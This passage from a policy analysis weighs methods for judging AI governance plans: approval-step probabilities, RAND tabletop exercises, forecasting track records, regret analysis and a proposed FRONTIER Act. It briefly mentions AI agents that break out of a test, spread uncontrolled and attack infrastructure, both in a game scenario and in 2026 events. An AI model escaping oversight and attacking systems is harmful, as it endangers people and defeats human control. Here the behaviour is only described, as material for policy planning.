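The scores measure only what a text is about. A clause exempting companies from audits could score as high as one requiring them, and a single strong passage can raise the score of a long bill. One of the experts suggested adding enforcement to every part of the scoring, but the tool's developers chose to measure emphasis rather than effect. SB 1047 would have received the same score before and after Newsom's veto. Neither this tool nor CSET's audit measures political feasibility.

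### Counting the approvals a plan needs

In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration promised the city $23 million for public works, including a marine terminal and an aircraft hangar. Officials expected the projects to create about 3,000 jobs. The programme had money and hardly any opponents. Three years later the agency had spent about $3 million, much of it on a road overpass and architects' fees.

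Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decisions that the programme depended on, which required 70 separate agreements. Even if each agreement had a 99% chance of being reached, independent of the others, the chance of reaching all 70 would be only about half.

The same arithmetic applies to AI plans. Suppose Congress considers a law that would require a licence to release a frontier model. Seven things have to happen before it stops a dangerous release:

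1. Committees in both chambers approve the bill.
2. Both chambers pass it.
3. The president signs it.
4. Congress gives the new agency enough money.
5. The agency hires people who can judge a frontier model.
6. Its rules survive a lawsuit.
7. It refuses a licence to a dangerous model, despite pressure from the company.

If a strategy depends on seven independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. At 90% each, it is about 48%. A plan can therefore be likely to fail even when each of its steps is likely to succeed.

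The steps are not independent, though, because the president's attitude and the public mood affect nearly all of them. Suppose the political climate is favourable half the time, when each step has a 95% chance of success, and hostile the other half, when each has a 65% chance. Each step still averages 80%, but the plan succeeds 70% of the time in the favourable climate and 5% of the time in the hostile one, an average of 37%. This is higher than the 21% for independent steps because the failures are concentrated in the hostile periods.

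Supporters can also try again after a failure. If they get two attempts at each step, the chances rise steeply:

| | One attempt at each step | Two attempts at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Independent steps, 80% each | 21% | 75% |
| Independent steps, 90% each | 48% | 93% |
| Shared climate, averaging 80% | 37% | 69% |

A shared political climate helps when there is only one attempt but hurts when there are two, because a second attempt in a hostile climate runs into the same opposition. Waiting for the climate to change, for example after an election, makes more sense than trying again immediately, but waiting is risky if AI is advancing quickly. If each attempt takes six months, the seven steps take three and a half years even if every first attempt succeeds.

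The political scientist Elinor Bowen argued for retries in a 1982 reply to Pressman and Wildavsky, and noted that supporters can bundle several agreements into one deal.

A second route to the same result also helps, but less than it would if the two routes didn't depend on the same political climate. Suppose supporters could also get licensing through the annual defence bill, with a 50% chance of full success in the favourable climate and 10% in the hostile one. The chance that at least one route succeeds would then be about 50%, up from 37% with the first route alone. Treating the routes as independent would give 56%.

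Scott Wiener's SB 1047 failed in California, but his later bill, SB 53, became law without SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases. Politicians often get past a veto point by giving something up, so an analyst should estimate the chances of strong and weak versions of a proposal separately.

The number of steps is also partly arbitrary. An analyst can make any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, unless the probability of each step rises to match. The analyst should estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, a Congress that has just created a licensing agency is more likely to fund it than a typical Congress would be.

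### What tabletop exercises have found

A tabletop exercise is a structured game in which people play governments or firms and decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. In one called Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies as AI becomes more powerful, and facilitators decide the consequences of the teams' choices.

The facilitators drew lessons from 43 games over four years. Races between the teams were destabilising, companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments', and cybersecurity was critical. Players often made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These lessons are the facilitators' observations, not findings from a controlled experiment, and a game built around competition may produce more racing than the real world would.

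RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises about AGI. Girven, who works on them, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs. Each run lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation. They usually play the senior officials on the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president. The crisis develops over two turns.

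*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one scenario. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

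The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan. If they blamed an AI agent, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both. They thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected machines and had no plan for doing so. But they found some "no-regret" measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

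Other scenarios tested different weaknesses. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company claims to have built it already. The players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, and their more aggressive options meant bypassing normal government process. Plans that rely on stable procedure may therefore fail in the emergencies they are meant for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that players wanted better biological surveillance and earlier warnings.

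It is less clear how closely the players resemble real officials. Of the 50 people in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Each player represented the interests of a post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. Players also had no donors, no careers at stake and no rival trying to take over their agency, so the exercise leaves out much of what Allison's bargaining model describes, including the kind of contest between officials that sidelined CAISI in 2026.

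Experience seems to affect how people play. In 2006 the political scientist Alex Mintz and two colleagues gave the same counterterrorism problem to students and to military officers, and the two groups made noticeably different decisions. Some evidence also supports role-play. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, had students act out eight real conflicts, disguised so that the students would not recognise them. Their decisions matched the real outcome about 62% of the time, compared with 31% for predictions by game theorists. But most of Green's cases were disputes such as strikes and takeovers, where a student can grasp a negotiator's interests from a short briefing. Students may be much less able to imitate a Treasury secretary in a national emergency.

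Real events in 2026 only partly resembled the RAND scenario. In July, AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, but OpenAI disclosed its own agents' part in it, so nobody had to decide whether to blame China. RAND's players had doubted the government's ability to shut down machines, but when officials wanted two Claude models offline in June, they used an export rule. The players faced a harder problem because their agents had already spread. Such exercises are probably more useful for finding missing plans and equipment than for predicting what a particular administration will do.

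### Forecasts and track records

One advantage of forecasts is that people can check them later. On a prediction market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 15 cents implies a chance of roughly 15%. An expert panel combines its members' estimates. A common measure of accuracy for both is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

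Suppose that in January 2026 one forecaster gave a 10% chance that Congress would enact safety requirements for frontier models by early December, and another gave 60%. Congress did not, so the first gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.36, where lower is better. One question is weak evidence of who forecasts better, since an event with a 60% chance fails to happen four times in ten. A forecaster needs dozens of resolved questions before the scores mean much, and there have been few AI laws to forecast. Verbal judgements such as Leicht's in early 2025 are even harder to score, because readers can disagree about what would have counted as a mistake.

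Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 political experts over about two decades and reported in 2005 that they did worse on average than simple rules for extending past trends. In later forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies, he and his colleagues found some people who forecast consistently well. These people tended to start from base rates and revise their estimates often. Most of the tournament questions resolved within about a year, so the results give more reason to trust forecasts about the next session of Congress than *AI 2040*'s estimates of Plan A's chances.

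Prediction market prices can be unreliable because few people may trade on an obscure bill. The wording of a contract can also decide the result. For example, the chip controls in the defence bill may or may not count as "federal AI legislation". Long delays distort prices too. If a contract on a treaty by the end of 2029 trades at 5 cents, someone certain that the treaty won't happen can pay 95 cents for the opposite contract, which returns $1 three years later. That is a gain of about 1.7% a year, less than a savings account might pay, so the price may stay at 5 cents even when informed traders think the chance is much lower.

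A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. Members of the 2023–24 Congress introduced about 16,000 bills, and 274 became law, or less than 2%. *Radical Optionality* points out that only 27 became law in the first year. But many bills never have a serious chance, so 2% is too pessimistic for one that leaders of both parties support. The three best-known state bills on frontier models, SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, are a closer comparison. All three passed their legislatures, and two became law after losing important provisions. However, three cases are very few, and California and New York are more favourable to regulation than Washington.

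Other base rates help with later stages of a plan. Congress has overridden only about 7% of the vetoes it had a chance to override. The political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period, which is a concern for any plan that needs an agency to last for decades.

Senate rejections understate how often treaties fail, because presidents seldom push for a vote they expect to lose. The Senate has voted down only about 20 treaties in its history, including President Clinton's nuclear test ban treaty, which got 48 votes in 1999, well short of the two-thirds it needed. An AI treaty might never reach a Senate vote, so a forecaster also needs to know how often governments begin talks on limiting a valuable technology and fail to agree.

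### Finding measures that work under several governments

Nobody can reliably forecast who will control the White House in 2030 or how they will use its powers. A planner can describe several possible governments, estimate how each measure would perform under every one, and look for measures that don't do very badly under any of them.

Suppose a planner considers a government that is competent and cautious, one that is understaffed, and one that uses its powers to punish opponents. These invented scores show how much safer or more dangerous each measure would make the country:

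| | Competent | Understaffed | Vindictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency | 10 | 2 | −8 |
| Testing centre that must publish | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| No new measure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is the gap between a measure's score and the best available score under the same government. The licensing agency's largest regret is 9, under the vindictive government, where it scores −8 and the testing centre scores 1. The testing centre's largest regret is 5, under the competent government, and the largest regret from doing nothing is 10. A planner who wanted to keep the largest regret as small as possible would choose the testing centre.

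That choice can be too cautious. If the planner thinks there is a 70% chance of a competent government, 20% of an understaffed one and 10% of a vindictive one, licensing has an average score of 6.6 and the testing centre only 4.2. The method also depends on the planner's list of governments. Few planners in 2023 would have listed a government that banned compulsory licensing and then, ten days later, required a licence for a single company's models.

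The best-developed strategy of this kind is *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows how, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to build. They therefore want governments to avoid strict rules for now while spending almost without limit on their ability to regulate later. They argue that the stakes justify this spending even if there is a 95% chance that the money will be wasted.

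Winter and Bullock propose measures that include reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and faster hiring of technical staff. They would also let an agency update the legal definition of a frontier model. Most of these measures would cost companies very little. Winter and Bullock calculate that the Biden administration's proposed reporting rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

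Winter and Bullock claim that the measures they list are politically more realistic than a treaty or a ban on data centres. That is probably right, but the government abandoned the reporting rule after Trump revoked Biden's order, even though the rule cost companies little. Winter and Bullock concede that lawmakers have treated a bill to set up federal model evaluations as a messaging exercise with no serious chance of passing. Of the measures on their list, state transparency laws have lasted best.

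Officials can also misuse government capacity. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan partly because of the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In a shorter article, Bullock (2026) admits he cannot promise that officials will never abuse the powers he does recommend. One reader replied that radical optionality is difficult when regulators are becoming more political. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. A large expert staff is less useful if a president can fill the top posts with loyalists.

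Other groups are looking for similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two Democratic members of Congress and outside experts discussed "no-regrets" steps against misuse and loss of control. The participants agreed that AI could create serious security risks but were unsure how soon.

Equipment for verifying a pause would score poorly on a test of steady performance, so a planner who kept only the no-regret measures would neglect it. The portfolio argument is a reason to spend some of the budget on it anyway.

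### The FRONTIER Act under each method

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act is a good test case, because it combines disclosure, audits, private verifiers and emergency orders, and Congress has not yet voted on it.

An assumption audit would find the bill weakest on staffing, because it relies on skilled people at both the Commerce Department and the private verifiers. This reliance reflects versions of the two assumptions about talent that CSET found in four of its five proposals. The text-scoring tool would probably rate the bill well on safety, since the text covers audits and incident reports, but the score would not reflect the staff the Commerce Department actually has.

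Counting the approvals the bill needs suggests that the main obstacles are the Senate and the president. Suppose the bill has a 90% chance of passing the House in the new Congress, a 70% chance of clearing a Senate committee, a 40% chance of then winning 60 votes, and a 40% chance of getting Trump's signature. These guesses give it about a 10% chance of becoming law. If there is then a 60% chance that the department can run the system and a 50% chance that the secretary would use an emergency order when needed, the whole plan has about a 3% chance of working.

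Starting from the 2% base rate for ordinary bills gives a broadly similar answer. The estimate should be a good deal higher for a bill with sponsors from both parties and a friendly House majority, but the likely veto keeps it low. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because both depend on the same view of Trump.

A tabletop exercise would make the emergency orders look like the most valuable part of the bill, because RAND's players wanted to stop selected systems quickly and the orders are meant to do that. The exercise would also expose two gaps. The 26 deaths in the Robot Insurgency scenario would not by themselves meet the bill's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, though the danger of further attacks might meet it. An order to a developer would also do little about agents that had already spread to other people's computers.

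Testing the bill under several governments suggests that its emergency orders are the most dangerous part, because a vindictive secretary could use them against a disfavoured company despite the bill's safeguards. Preemption is another risk under an administration hostile to regulation. Winter and Bullock's approach would support the reports and audits much more than the emergency orders, and it accepts preemption when a federal rule replaces the state one.

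The methods' results therefore differ most on the emergency orders. More data on Congress would not resolve the difference, because the exercise assumes officials who are trying to stop a real danger, while the scenario test includes officials who are not. Supporters could separate the orders from the rest of the bill. If they offered the reporting and testing provisions first and the chance of Trump signing rose from 40% to 70%, the chance of enactment would rise from about 10% to 18%. They could keep the emergency orders provision drafted for the next serious incident, but until Congress passed it, officials who needed to stop a model would still have to rely on tools such as the export rule that Lutnick used in June.
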